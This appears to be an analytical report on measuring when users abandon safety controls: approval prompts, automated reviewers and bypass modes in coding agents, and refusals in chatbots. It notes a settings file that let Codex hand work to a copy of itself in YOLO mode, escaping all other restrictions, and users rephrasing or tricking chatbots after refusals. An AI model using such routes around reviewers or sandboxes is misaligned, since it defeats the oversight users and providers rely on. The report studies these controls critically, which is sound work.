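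The researchers also trained a model to predict each person's decisions. In simulation, its predictions were right 96.8% of the time after 12 prompts. For ten of the 131 participants, an average of 17.6% of the predictions were uncertain. If the system had asked these users about only the uncertain decisions, they would still have seen a prompt about every 85 seconds, because apps in the earlier study made a sensitive request about every 15 seconds.

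### Report-only modes

Security software often has a report-only mode, in which a control runs on current activity and logs what it would have blocked without blocking it. Website owners can use one to test a Content Security Policy, which tells browsers what scripts a page may run. Linux administrators can do something similar with SELinux, which restricts what programs may do.

A report-only test avoids some problems with old traces because the control runs on current work and can use information that nobody thought to record before. But nobody sees a prompt, so the test provides no evidence about how much prompting people will tolerate. It also lets through actions that the control would have stopped, so some later log entries may describe events that would not have happened with the control on.

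### Tests on recorded approvals

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have tested automated reviewers by replaying recorded activity. Trębacz and colleagues replayed requests from March 2026 that OpenAI staff had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. If the staff were always right, the other 0.9% were false alarms.

But some of the approvals may have been careless. OpenAI lists fatigue and lack of expertise among the reasons users approve commands they don't fully understand. Suppose the staff approved 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A reviewer that scored 99.1% would have rejected 90 requests, which could include all ten dangerous ones or none of them.

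The acceptance rate therefore measures friction, not safety. Tuning a reviewer to agree with careless users would train it to copy their mistakes. OpenAI measured safety separately, with artificial examples of dangerous actions.

Experts could re-examine the 90 requests on which the staff and the reviewer disagreed, without knowing who had approved what. That would show how many rejections were right, but it would not find dangerous requests that both had approved. If there were five such requests among the other 9,910, a random sample of 500 would have a 77% chance of missing them all.

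The test also left out requests that staff had denied, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer would have denied them too. It didn't cover actions that never produced a request either. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff had allowed every command that began with "python", so Codex could run those commands without asking.

Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) from its employees' use of Claude Code. The reviewer blocked 40 of them, or 0.4%. Anthropic calls this the false-positive rate, but does not describe checking that all 10,000 calls were harmless. If ten were dangerous and the reviewer caught them all, a quarter of the blocks would have been correct.

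Anthropic also used the replay to compare two designs. A fast first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the calls, or about 850. Adding a slower second stage to recheck the flagged calls reduced this to 40. The difference is large enough that a few wrong labels would not affect the comparison.

### What changes when the control goes live

The 40 blocks do not show how often Anthropic's reviewer would interrupt a user. When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude Code receives the reason and tries another approach. It asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. In a replay, the agent made the recorded calls without having been blocked, so the trace does not show whether a second or third block would have followed the first.

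The result depends heavily on how the agent reacts to a block. If blocks occurred at random in 0.4% of calls, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million calls. But an agent that has just been blocked may try something similar. If the reviewer blocks 30% of the calls that follow a block, three in a row would begin about once in 2,800 calls.

A company can partly solve this by replaying a trace up to the block and then letting the agent continue live. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) used this method in *When Users Change Their Mind* to study how web-browsing agents respond when a user changes a request. They replayed a recorded run to 60% of its length, inserted a new message, and let the agent continue. A company could insert a block instead, but it would need to restore everything to its state at that moment, which is easier with test websites than with a developer's computer connected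 to live services.

Traces can also go out of date when the agent's model changes. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) reran five tasks on which coding agents had made mistakes, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 with and without the fixes he had since introduced. The agent completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the old mistake did not recur even without its fix. The study used one person's repository and ran each version only three times, so some mistakes may have failed to recur by chance. Still, a control tested only on old traces may seem to prevent mistakes that the current model no longer makes.

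Developers who see too many prompts may also adapt by giving the agent smaller jobs or writing broader allow rules. Other companies may change their products, as software makers did after Windows Vista introduced User Account Control. A replay of activity from Vista's first months would have greatly overestimated the later burden of its prompts.

Some of these changes reduce prompts by making the control less effective. A developer who allows every shell command will see fewer prompts and may never want to switch them off. In a forecast based only on switch-offs, this would count as a success.

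#### Users who have already left

Traces often leave out the users who found a control most burdensome. At the hypothetical company in the opening section, the ten heavy users each switched off the prompts after 10 of their 60 sessions. The company would count 200 prompts per heavy user if it replayed only the sessions with prompts on, and 1,200 if it replayed them all. At a hazard of 0.1% per prompt, the forecast chance that a heavy user abandons the prompts would rise from 18% to 70%.

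Logs from all sessions would fix this gap but would still not include people who had already moved to another product. Research samples can have the same problem. In their second study, 203 people installed the modified software, but Wijesekera and colleagues analysed only the 131 who used it for at least 20 days. Some of the others may have joined too late to reach 20 days, but anyone who left before then because the daily questions were annoying is also missing from the results.

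### An accurate prediction that did harm

Experiments with automated critics show how far results on recorded activity can differ from results in live use. A critic is a model that monitors an agent's work and predicts whether the agent will fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on recorded runs and tested it on tasks that were not in its training data. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that, given one step from a failed run and one from a successful run, it rated the step from the failed run as riskier 94% of the time.

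They then let the critic intervene in live runs. When it predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action and had the agent try again, or added a warning. They tested this on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The success rate of an agent built on the model MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to 38%. An agent built on GLM-4.7 did no worse in the best of the four settings they tried.

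The 0.94 combines results for three models. For MiniMax-M2.1 alone, the score was slightly lower, at 0.90, but that is still high and hardly accounts for such a large drop. Vasudev and colleagues explain it by distinguishing the runs that an intervention rescues from those it disrupts. If *p* is the share of runs that would fail without the critic, *r* the share of those that it rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils, then

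change in success rate = *p* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*

The critic raises the success rate only if *p*, the share of runs that fail without it, is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of failures it rescues and *d* is the share of successes it spoils. In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, the agent failed about 89% of the time, and the critic rescued about 12% of the failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes. The failure rate was above the threshold of about 82%, and the critic raised the success rate by almost five points. The agents succeeded more often on HotPotQA, so the critic had more successful runs to spoil.

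Most of what a safety control interrupts is harmless, but preventing one serious accident can justify many interruptions. Its success rate is therefore not enough to judge it. Its designers still need to know how much good work it disrupts, and they can't learn that from replay.

A critic with a high AUROC may still be unable to recognise when a run is going wrong. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), which examines failure prediction for coding agents, points out that a predictor can score well just by recognising difficult tasks. The paper recommends comparing runs of the same task and judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

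A model might accurately predict who will switch off a control because it identifies heavy users. That accuracy would not show that those users would have kept the control on if they had seen fewer prompts.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a 50-task pilot with and without the critic before deploying it. This takes little effort and can detect a large drop in task success, though some of the estimates will be rough. In the household pilot, only about five of the 50 tasks in each run succeeded without the critic, so the pilot gave little evidence of how many successes the critic would spoil. A pilot for abandonment would also take much longer, because users may tolerate a control for weeks before they switch it off.

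### Checking a forecast against real abandonment

No published study appears to have compared a replay-based forecast of abandonment with the number of users who later gave up the control. Li and colleagues compared their replay results with live tests, but they were predicting clicks. *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)* extended the phone research by adding to Android a model that predicts privacy decisions. It examines whether the model makes the decisions users want, not whether users keep the prompts on.

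A company could run the missing test fairly easily by publishing its forecast before releasing the control and then following every user for several months, including those who left. A group of 100 developers would be enough to distinguish a true abandonment rate of 13% from one of 51%. Allowing for chance variation, between 6 and 20 developers would usually abandon the control at the first rate, and between 41 and 61 at the second.

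The company should also randomly assign users to two versions of the control, one of which produces twice as many prompts. It could always find a hazard that fitted the result from one version, so the test is whether the same hazard fits both. If 7% of users gave up after 72 prompts, a constant hazard implies that about 13% would give up after 144. If 30% gave up instead, each extra prompt would be more likely to make users give up than the last, and the simple formula would underestimate how many people would abandon a heavier control.

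## Approval prompts in coding agents

Forecasts of abandonment depend on how real users respond to prompts. In 2026, Anthropic and Amazon published figures that give an idea of how often users of their coding agents approve prompts, weaken them with broad rules or work without them. Anthropic's figures, for Claude Code, came out in August, and Amazon's, for Kiro, in November. OpenAI had described the same habits in April, mostly without numbers. None of the companies has reported how many prompts users saw before switching them off, so nobody can use these figures to calculate a hazard, the chance that a user who still has prompts on will switch them off at the next one.

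### How prompts, rules and sandboxes fit together

Before a coding agent acts, the software around the model checks the action against a list of rules. In Kiro, a rule can allow the action, deny it or require the user's approval (Giri and Raina, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, 2026). If no rule covers the action, the outcome depends on the mode the user has chosen.

An approval prompt typically lets the user run a command, refuse it, or run it and stop being asked about similar ones. Wang and colleagues found that most prompts show only the raw command, which can be hard to judge even when it is short. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in setup.py, so a developer could read the prompt carefully and still not know what they were approving.

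Choosing "don't ask again" creates an allow rule, which users can also write by hand in a settings file. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" is broader than it looks, because Python can run any program, including one the agent has just written.

An appendix to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes a settings file for Claude Code that combines broad and narrow rules. It allows all shell commands and file edits by default, but bars the agent from searching the web, using the download programs curl and wget, or opening certain folders that hold passwords and keys. These bans block the obvious routes to the internet, but a few lines of Python can download a file without curl or wget. The settings also turn on a sandbox, which might stop that script, depending on how the sandbox is configured.

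A prompt controls whether a command runs, while a sandbox limits what the command can reach. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands without asking. It has no network access and needs approval for anything outside these limits. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that sandboxing reduced prompts in Claude Code by 84%. But Anthropic says sandboxes take work to maintain because users have to configure them for each new capability.

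Bypass modes remove the prompts entirely. Kiro has a "trust-all-tools" setting, and GitHub's Copilot CLI has a "YOLO mode". Codex's Full Access mode also removes the sandbox. In Claude Code, users have to turn on bypass mode themselves, with a command-line option or in their own settings. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file can't turn it on, so downloading someone else's project doesn't disable the prompts.

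Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 systems in April 2026 and found approval prompts, configurable limits and user-written policies each in at least two-thirds of them. They did not measure how many people used these features. They also found that permissions usually only widened during a session, because each "always allow" click added to what the agent could do and hardly any system showed users how much they had allowed.

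In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated reviewer replaces most approval prompts. The survey by Wang and colleagues is therefore already out of date in saying that no production system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe.

### What the companies report

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts for single actions but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

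Anthropic had earlier put the approval rate at 93%, and the company does not explain the increase. If careless users had moved to broad rules or bypass mode, the rate among the remaining prompts should have fallen. The agent may have improved and proposed fewer actions worth denying. Users may also have become less careful, or Anthropic may have calculated the rate differently.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. The last two figures appear to be shares of all active users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they are shares of only the users who wrote rules, about half wrote a broad one.

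The share of users with a hand-written rule grew by about five percentage points every five weeks. If nobody joined or left, that would mean about 2% of the users without a rule wrote their first one each week.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Giri and Raina report Amazon's figures from one week of interactive command-line sessions in Kiro. Kiro showed an approval prompt before 15.8% of the agent's actions, and users approved 97.1% of those prompts, so they denied about one in 220 of all actions. In the same week, 13.4% of sessions started with trust-all-tools on. They describe the data as internal, so it could cover Amazon's customers or only its staff.

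OpenAI's account gives no comparable percentages. Trębacz and colleagues also describe users who switch to Full Access. They found one settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself in YOLO mode, so the agent could avoid all the other restrictions by handing its work to the copy.

### Careless approval, workaround or abandonment?

The figures describe different responses, and some combine two of them.

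| Figure | Out of | Response | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% approved in Claude Code, 97.1% in Kiro | prompts | Approval, some of it careless | Most actions are harmless |
| 3% of actions rejected, against 39% of plans | actions and plans presented | Possibly careless approval | Plans give users more to disagree with |
| 49.5% had written a shell allow rule | active command-line users | Workaround, if the rule is broad | Narrow rules can be sensible |
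| 62% had used bypass mode or "don't ask again" | users | Workaround and abandonment combined | One click is enough to count |
| 25% started in bypass mode in Claude Code, 13.4% with all tools trusted in Kiro | sessions | Abandonment | Some users may have had other protection |
| "Sizable minority" allowed all Python commands in Codex | users inside OpenAI | Workaround | No exact number |

Anthropic says its users' approval rate suggests that many of them click through reflexively. But careful users would also approve nearly everything if dangerous actions were rare. Many prompts are trivial. An Amazon employee quoted by Giri and Raina received 15 approval requests while setting up a workspace, for commands such as "ls", which only lists files.

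The difference between how often users reject plans and how often they reject commands is better evidence, because both rates come from the same product. But a plan can contain a dozen decisions, and users may reject a plan just to ask for changes, so a user could read plans and commands equally carefully and still reject far more plans.

The 62% is the least informative figure because it includes both a developer who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command and one who always works without prompts. The 25% clearly describes sessions without prompts, but heavy users may account for most of them. Anthropic doesn't say how many people were involved, or how many of the sessions ran in a sandbox or on a disposable machine, where skipping prompts is less risky.

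The difference between 25% in Claude Code and 13.4% in Kiro is hard to interpret because it could reflect the number of prompts, how easy the bypass is to find, or who uses each product. All three companies published their figures while promoting an automated reviewer as the alternative to manual approval. That gave them a reason to present prompts unfavourably, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

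Independent researchers found similar habits in a survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026 (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review does not catch every harmful action, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

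Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than developers who didn't know of any. Knowing about the danger may not make people more careful, but heavy users could also be more likely both to hear of incidents and to approve without looking. The survey relied on self-reports, and the researchers excluded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions because they were incomplete, duplicated, completed too quickly or otherwise suspect. The question also didn't distinguish risky approvals from sensible ones, such as letting an agent read ordinary project files.

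Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the time they had and what could go wrong. Some set limits in advance, some watched the agent work, and some reviewed the result afterwards. A quick approval may therefore come from a developer who intends to check the work later. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because people may approve out of fatigue.

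Users who turn off approval prompts may still supervise the agent. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting an agent that is heading in the wrong direction can be a better use of attention than approving each step, but it provides little protection against a single command that does damage in a second.

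Failures of user review can contribute to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and attributes 105 of them partly to such failures. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompts had not made the command's effects clear. A few reports involved both. These reports can't show how risky bypass mode is, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

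### One dangerous prompt among many

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by planting a dangerous command among ordinary prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and told them they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring.

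Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

The testers denied 13.6% of the commands, and the reviewer blocked 89%. The rest of this table follows from how often the two disagreed, which Anthropic also reports.

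| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the reviewer and a tester would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), hardly more than the reviewer stopped alone. Testers denied 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands the reviewer missed may also have been harder for people to recognise, which would make a human less useful as a backup.

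Anthropic does not report how often the testers denied ordinary prompts. If they denied 3%, the rate among Claude Code's users, they were more than four times as likely to deny the dangerous command as an ordinary one. They would have been paying some attention, but far too little to provide much protection.

#### Did fatigue cause the misses?

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's catch rate did not change with session length. Anthropic interprets the decline as a sign that people do worse as sessions get longer.

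Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to plant the command or how many testers were in each group. Only testers with long sessions could see the command after 50 prompts, and they may have differed from the others from the start. For example, testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts than careful ones.

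Such differences between testers could produce the whole decline. Suppose careful testers catch 20% of dangerous commands and careless ones catch 5%, however many prompts they have already seen. If four-fifths of the testers who see the command early are careful, that group will catch 17%. If only careless testers reach 50 prompts, the late group will catch 5%. These rates would match Anthropic's figures even though nobody's attention had declined.

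People differ in how closely they supervise agents. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people as they each completed 20 tasks with a web-browsing agent. Some rarely stepped in and others often did, and these habits were consistent across tasks. The study covered browsing, not coding, but it makes it plausible that testers with short sessions differ from those with long ones.

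Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they saw them early. If everyone had done as well as the early group, the overall detection rate would have been 17% instead of 13.6%. Some testers may already have had a habit of approving prompts. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that it couldn't do real damage in a test environment.

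A better experiment would randomly assign testers to see the command after, say, five or 60 prompts, and give them all enough work to reach 60. It could also plant several commands in each session, although testers might become suspicious after the first one.

#### From paid testers to real projects

The testers had no project of their own to lose. In earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings, fewer participants clicked through a warning on a bank's site when they were using their own login details, so developers protecting their own work might catch more than 13.6%. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

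The testers' level of experience is also unclear. Anthropic describes them as "paid professional testers" in its text but as "paid developers" in a chart caption, which Willison (2026) quotes in a comment also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. They all came through one vendor, whose testers may have been used to completing tasks quickly for a fee. With a sample of 1,053 people, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way, but a different kind of tester could change it much more.

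Willison, an independent software developer and writer, accepts that people stop paying attention to frequent approval prompts and thinks auto mode is a better solution. He points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about how well it resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

The 89% also covers only commands that Anthropic submitted to the reviewer. In real use, some actions never reach it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test of an earlier version by researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. Of the agent's 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) were file edits within the project, which auto mode allowed without review. Manual approval in Claude Code does cover file edits, so the experiment behind the 89% left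 out actions that people have at least a chance to object to.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

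These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If monitoring flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, auto mode would have the higher overall rate of seriously harmful sessions, at 72 per 100,000 compared with 63 for manual approval. Users also chose their own mode, and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. This could be consistent with the experiment, since a developer may read one important request more carefully than the fiftieth routine one.

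### Rules that users write in advance

Developers often write allow rules mid-task to stop an interruption. People might set better limits if they wrote their rules beforehand, in plain language. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 American adults who did not work in the software industry.

All the participants supervised the same simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

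One group approved or denied every action. In the automatic-handling group, a model had decided beforehand to let eight actions run and send the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant for approval. Before the day began, participants in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

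| | Approval of every action | Automatic handling | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automatic-handling group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed nearly all the necessary actions in every group, so the other groups did not block more overreach simply by refusing everything.

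Most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The 67% approval rate is not directly comparable with the other groups' rates, because participants who chose "never" for an action, and were probably the most likely to refuse it, did not see prompts for it. But across all cases of overreach, including those that produced no prompt, 60% went ahead under user-written rules, compared with 40% when participants had to approve each action.

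Yan's experiment can't show why rule-writers approved more. They may have felt that choosing "ask" had already made them safe. Some participants approved actions that they had said before the task the assistant should never take. They did so in 24 of the 56 cases where an "ask" rule produced a prompt for such an action.

Participants were reluctant to choose "never" partly because the categories were broad. A ban on spending would have blocked the airport ride the user wanted as well as the lounge pass. Every action involving private information in the simulation was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the user wanted in that category. Yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" there too, which was reasonable because they could not know what requests would come.

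Recruitment for the rule-writing group continued after random assignment had ended, which could have made the groups differ. Among the participants recruited before then, only 16 wrote rules, but they blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, so the later recruits do not explain the result. The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data. Yan compared complete designs, so it is impossible to say whether the categories, the timing or writing the rules made the difference.

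The experiment also does not test an automated reviewer that blocks actions itself, as Claude Code's does. The model in the automatic-handling group passed all the overreach on to people, who then approved almost half of it. Those participants saw eight fewer prompts than the people who were asked to approve every action, but blocked no more overreach. In a session this short, fewer prompts did not make people more selective.

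Yan's participants blocked 60% of the overreach when asked to approve each action, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of what each action would do, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so they had frequent reasons to refuse. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single dangerous command among possibly dozens of routine ones. The overreach was also much milder than the dangerous commands. Participants approved a call to the airport 88% of the time, and many users would probably welcome that sort of initiative.

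## Refusals and filters in chatbots

The provider of a hosted chatbot controls its refusals, so a user who disagrees with one cannot override it the way a developer can approve an action despite a permission prompt. The refusal may come from the model itself or from a filter, a separate program that screens requests and answers. The user can accept the refusal, rephrase the request, give up the task or take it to another model.

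Even a control that people can click past may reduce how much they use a model. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 100 people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on four subjects and could press a button to see a language model's answer. For about half of them, the researchers added a second button on subjects where the person had beaten the model in a warm-up quiz. These people asked for the model's answer less often on all four subjects, including biology, where nobody saw the second button. The button's text also told them how their score compared with the model's, so lower trust in the model, rather than the extra click, may explain the drop. Refusals could have a similar effect if people who meet one also stop asking about other things.

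### How people rate refusals

On the website Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two models at once, then vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons in which the user sent only one prompt.

To sort the nearly 100,000 responses, Pasch labelled 3,500 by hand and trained a classifier on most of them. It was right for 88% of the responses he had set aside for testing. He counted a refusal as ethical if it cited safety, the law or morals, and as technical if it cited only a lack of information or ability, such as being unable to look up today's gold price. Refusals that gave both kinds of reason counted as ethical. He used separate categories for responses that expressed a reservation but still attempted the task.

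| Response | Number | Won the vote | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | – |
| Answer with an ethical reservation | 1,235 | 38% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 4% |

Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse because people feel judged by them. That may be true, but the two kinds of refusal also respond to different kinds of request. A sensible user might vote for a model that replies that it doesn't have today's gold price over one that invents a price, but a user who asked for a rude joke has less reason to prefer a refusal.

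Most of the prompts that led to ethical refusals do not look dangerous. Pasch ran all 2,655 through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity, and it did not flag 1,859 of them (70%). Many of these were low-stakes requests, for example about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of votes on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones. On the 443 prompts flagged for illegal activity, refusals won 15% and tied 51%, perhaps because both models often refused.

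The votes show which response people prefer when a refusal and another model's response appear side by side. On an ordinary chatbot, the user sees only the refusal and has to decide whether looking elsewhere is worth the effort.

An experiment by Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested whether the style of a refusal matters. The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight responses from simulated chatbots, or 3,840 in total. Every request came with a motive for the participant to imagine. A request for classic jokes, for instance, might come from a humorist compiling a book or from someone looking for jokes to offend people with. Half of the responses were full answers, and the other half were refusals in one of four styles:

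- A direct refusal declined without elaborating.
- An explained refusal gave the reason.
- A redirection declined but offered related information.
- Partial compliance gave general information without usable details and never said that it was refusing.

Participants rated full answers higher than every style of refusal, whichever motive they had been given. But partial compliance lowered ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction, measured on a seven-point scale, by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Zheng and colleagues report this as a reduction of over 50% in negative perceptions, which refers to how far ratings fell, not how many people were annoyed.

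Partial compliance may have done well because some participants didn't notice that it was a refusal. They read one response each time and had no real use for the information. Someone who needed a specific answer would later discover that it was missing, and a daily user might learn to spot the style. One regular user interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) said she preferred blunt refusals to "camouflaged" ones because she could at least tell what had happened.

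User ratings are also a poor guide to safety. In the experiment, people who imagined having a malicious motive still preferred to get what they asked for. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found the same preference in real conversations, where users tended to praise models for not refusing improper requests. Tuning a chatbot to please all its users would therefore encourage it to comply with such requests.

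Neither Pasch nor Zheng and colleagues measured abandonment. The people who voted against refusals in Chatbot Arena may have returned the next day. Participants in the experiment said how willing they would be to use the chatbot again, but nobody checked whether they did, and people often keep using products that annoy them.

### What people do after a refusal

Conversation logs show what people did after a refusal, but simply comparing refused and answered requests is misleading because people who send risky requests tend to write fewer messages however the chatbot responds. Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, adjusted for what people had asked, the gap shrank to three points, which could have been due to chance.

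Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. If chance alone made the difference, the two users are comparable. Kireyev compared such conversations to see whether the user sent another message after the model's first response, adjusting for the content of the user's first message and how risky a moderation tool rated it.

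The data covered 354,127 English-language conversations with 15 models between 2023 and 2025. Some models appeared in two collections, which made 19 combinations of model and collection. Of these, 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

These effects are noticeable for the people refused but small across all of a chatbot's traffic. In a sample of 14,848 ordinary conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 5,822 began with a message that the moderation tool rated at least slightly risky. The model refused 540 of those messages. Kireyev estimates that a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points, so about 41 conversations, or 0.3% of the sample, ended early because of a refusal. Given the margin of error,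 the number could be from 15 to 68. The estimate leaves out refusals of messages that the tool rated harmless.

A small overall effect can also be the result of two larger, opposite effects that partly cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 people would send another message after getting an answer, and the other 40 would leave satisfied. If the chatbot refuses instead, 15 of the 60 might leave in frustration, while eight of the 40 stay to try again. The number who continue would fall by only seven, from 60 to 53, although the refusal changed what 23 people did.

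People who keep chatting after a refusal have usually not accepted it. Kireyev had a language model classify 3,046 messages that users sent after a chatbot refused a request. Of those that contained text, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to pressure or trick the chatbot into complying. In a comparison sample of 2,000 messages sent after the chatbot had answered, such attempts made up 6.5%. Some people who rephrased were probably clearing up a misunderstanding and others working around the refusal, but the classification does not separate them.

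In one collection of GPT-3.5 conversations, users appeared 8.2 points more likely to continue after a refusal, although this could have been due to chance. Of the follow-up messages with text, 78% renewed the request or escalated, so a company would have been wrong to count continued conversations as satisfied customers.

The method depends on Kireyev having accounted for every difference between requests that affects both the refusal and the user's next step. It also works poorly for the strictest models, because a model that nearly always refuses a request leaves few answered versions to compare. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky first messages, and the estimate for it was too imprecise to include in the main results. Both collections came from research projects whose users were often enthusiasts or testers, so ordinary customers may react differently.

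The log also ends when the user stops writing, so Kireyev measures how many people leave a conversation but not how many leave the product. A user who stops writing may have accepted the refusal, started a new chat, opened a competitor's chatbot or given up.

Kireyev cites Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues' (2020) study of a banking chatbot, in which about 45% of long-term abandonments came after a single failure to make progress and 90% after three or fewer. These figures cover only people who left, so they don't show how likely a failure was to make someone leave. Many people who stayed may also have met one. The failures were not necessarily refusals either.

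Interviews can reveal what people think and do after a chatbot refuses them. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had experienced a refusal, and interviewed six users. One came to think that the chatbot had stopped him for a good reason. Another understood that it was trying to be safe but still felt that nobody could help him. A third moved from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini, which she found less deep but more willing to guide her. These three reactions could have looked identical in ChatGPT's logs. Because the participants were few and had volunteered, the interviews can't establish how common such reactions are.

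### Moving to another model

To find out whether stricter controls drive people away, researchers would need data on how usage changed when a provider tightened them. OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o is the best-known case of users objecting to such a change, but it offers little evidence about usage. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought the old model back for paying users after a backlash. Users protested again, under the hashtag #keep4o, when OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o.

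*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts from this movement by theme. One theme was interference with the model, including safety mechanisms and routing, in which the provider passes a conversation to a different model. About 11% of the posts concerned collective action. Post counts don't measure how many users left, because one person can write hundreds of posts without cancelling a subscription and others leave without posting. No public figures seem to show how many left, or how many left because of safety controls rather than the new model's style.

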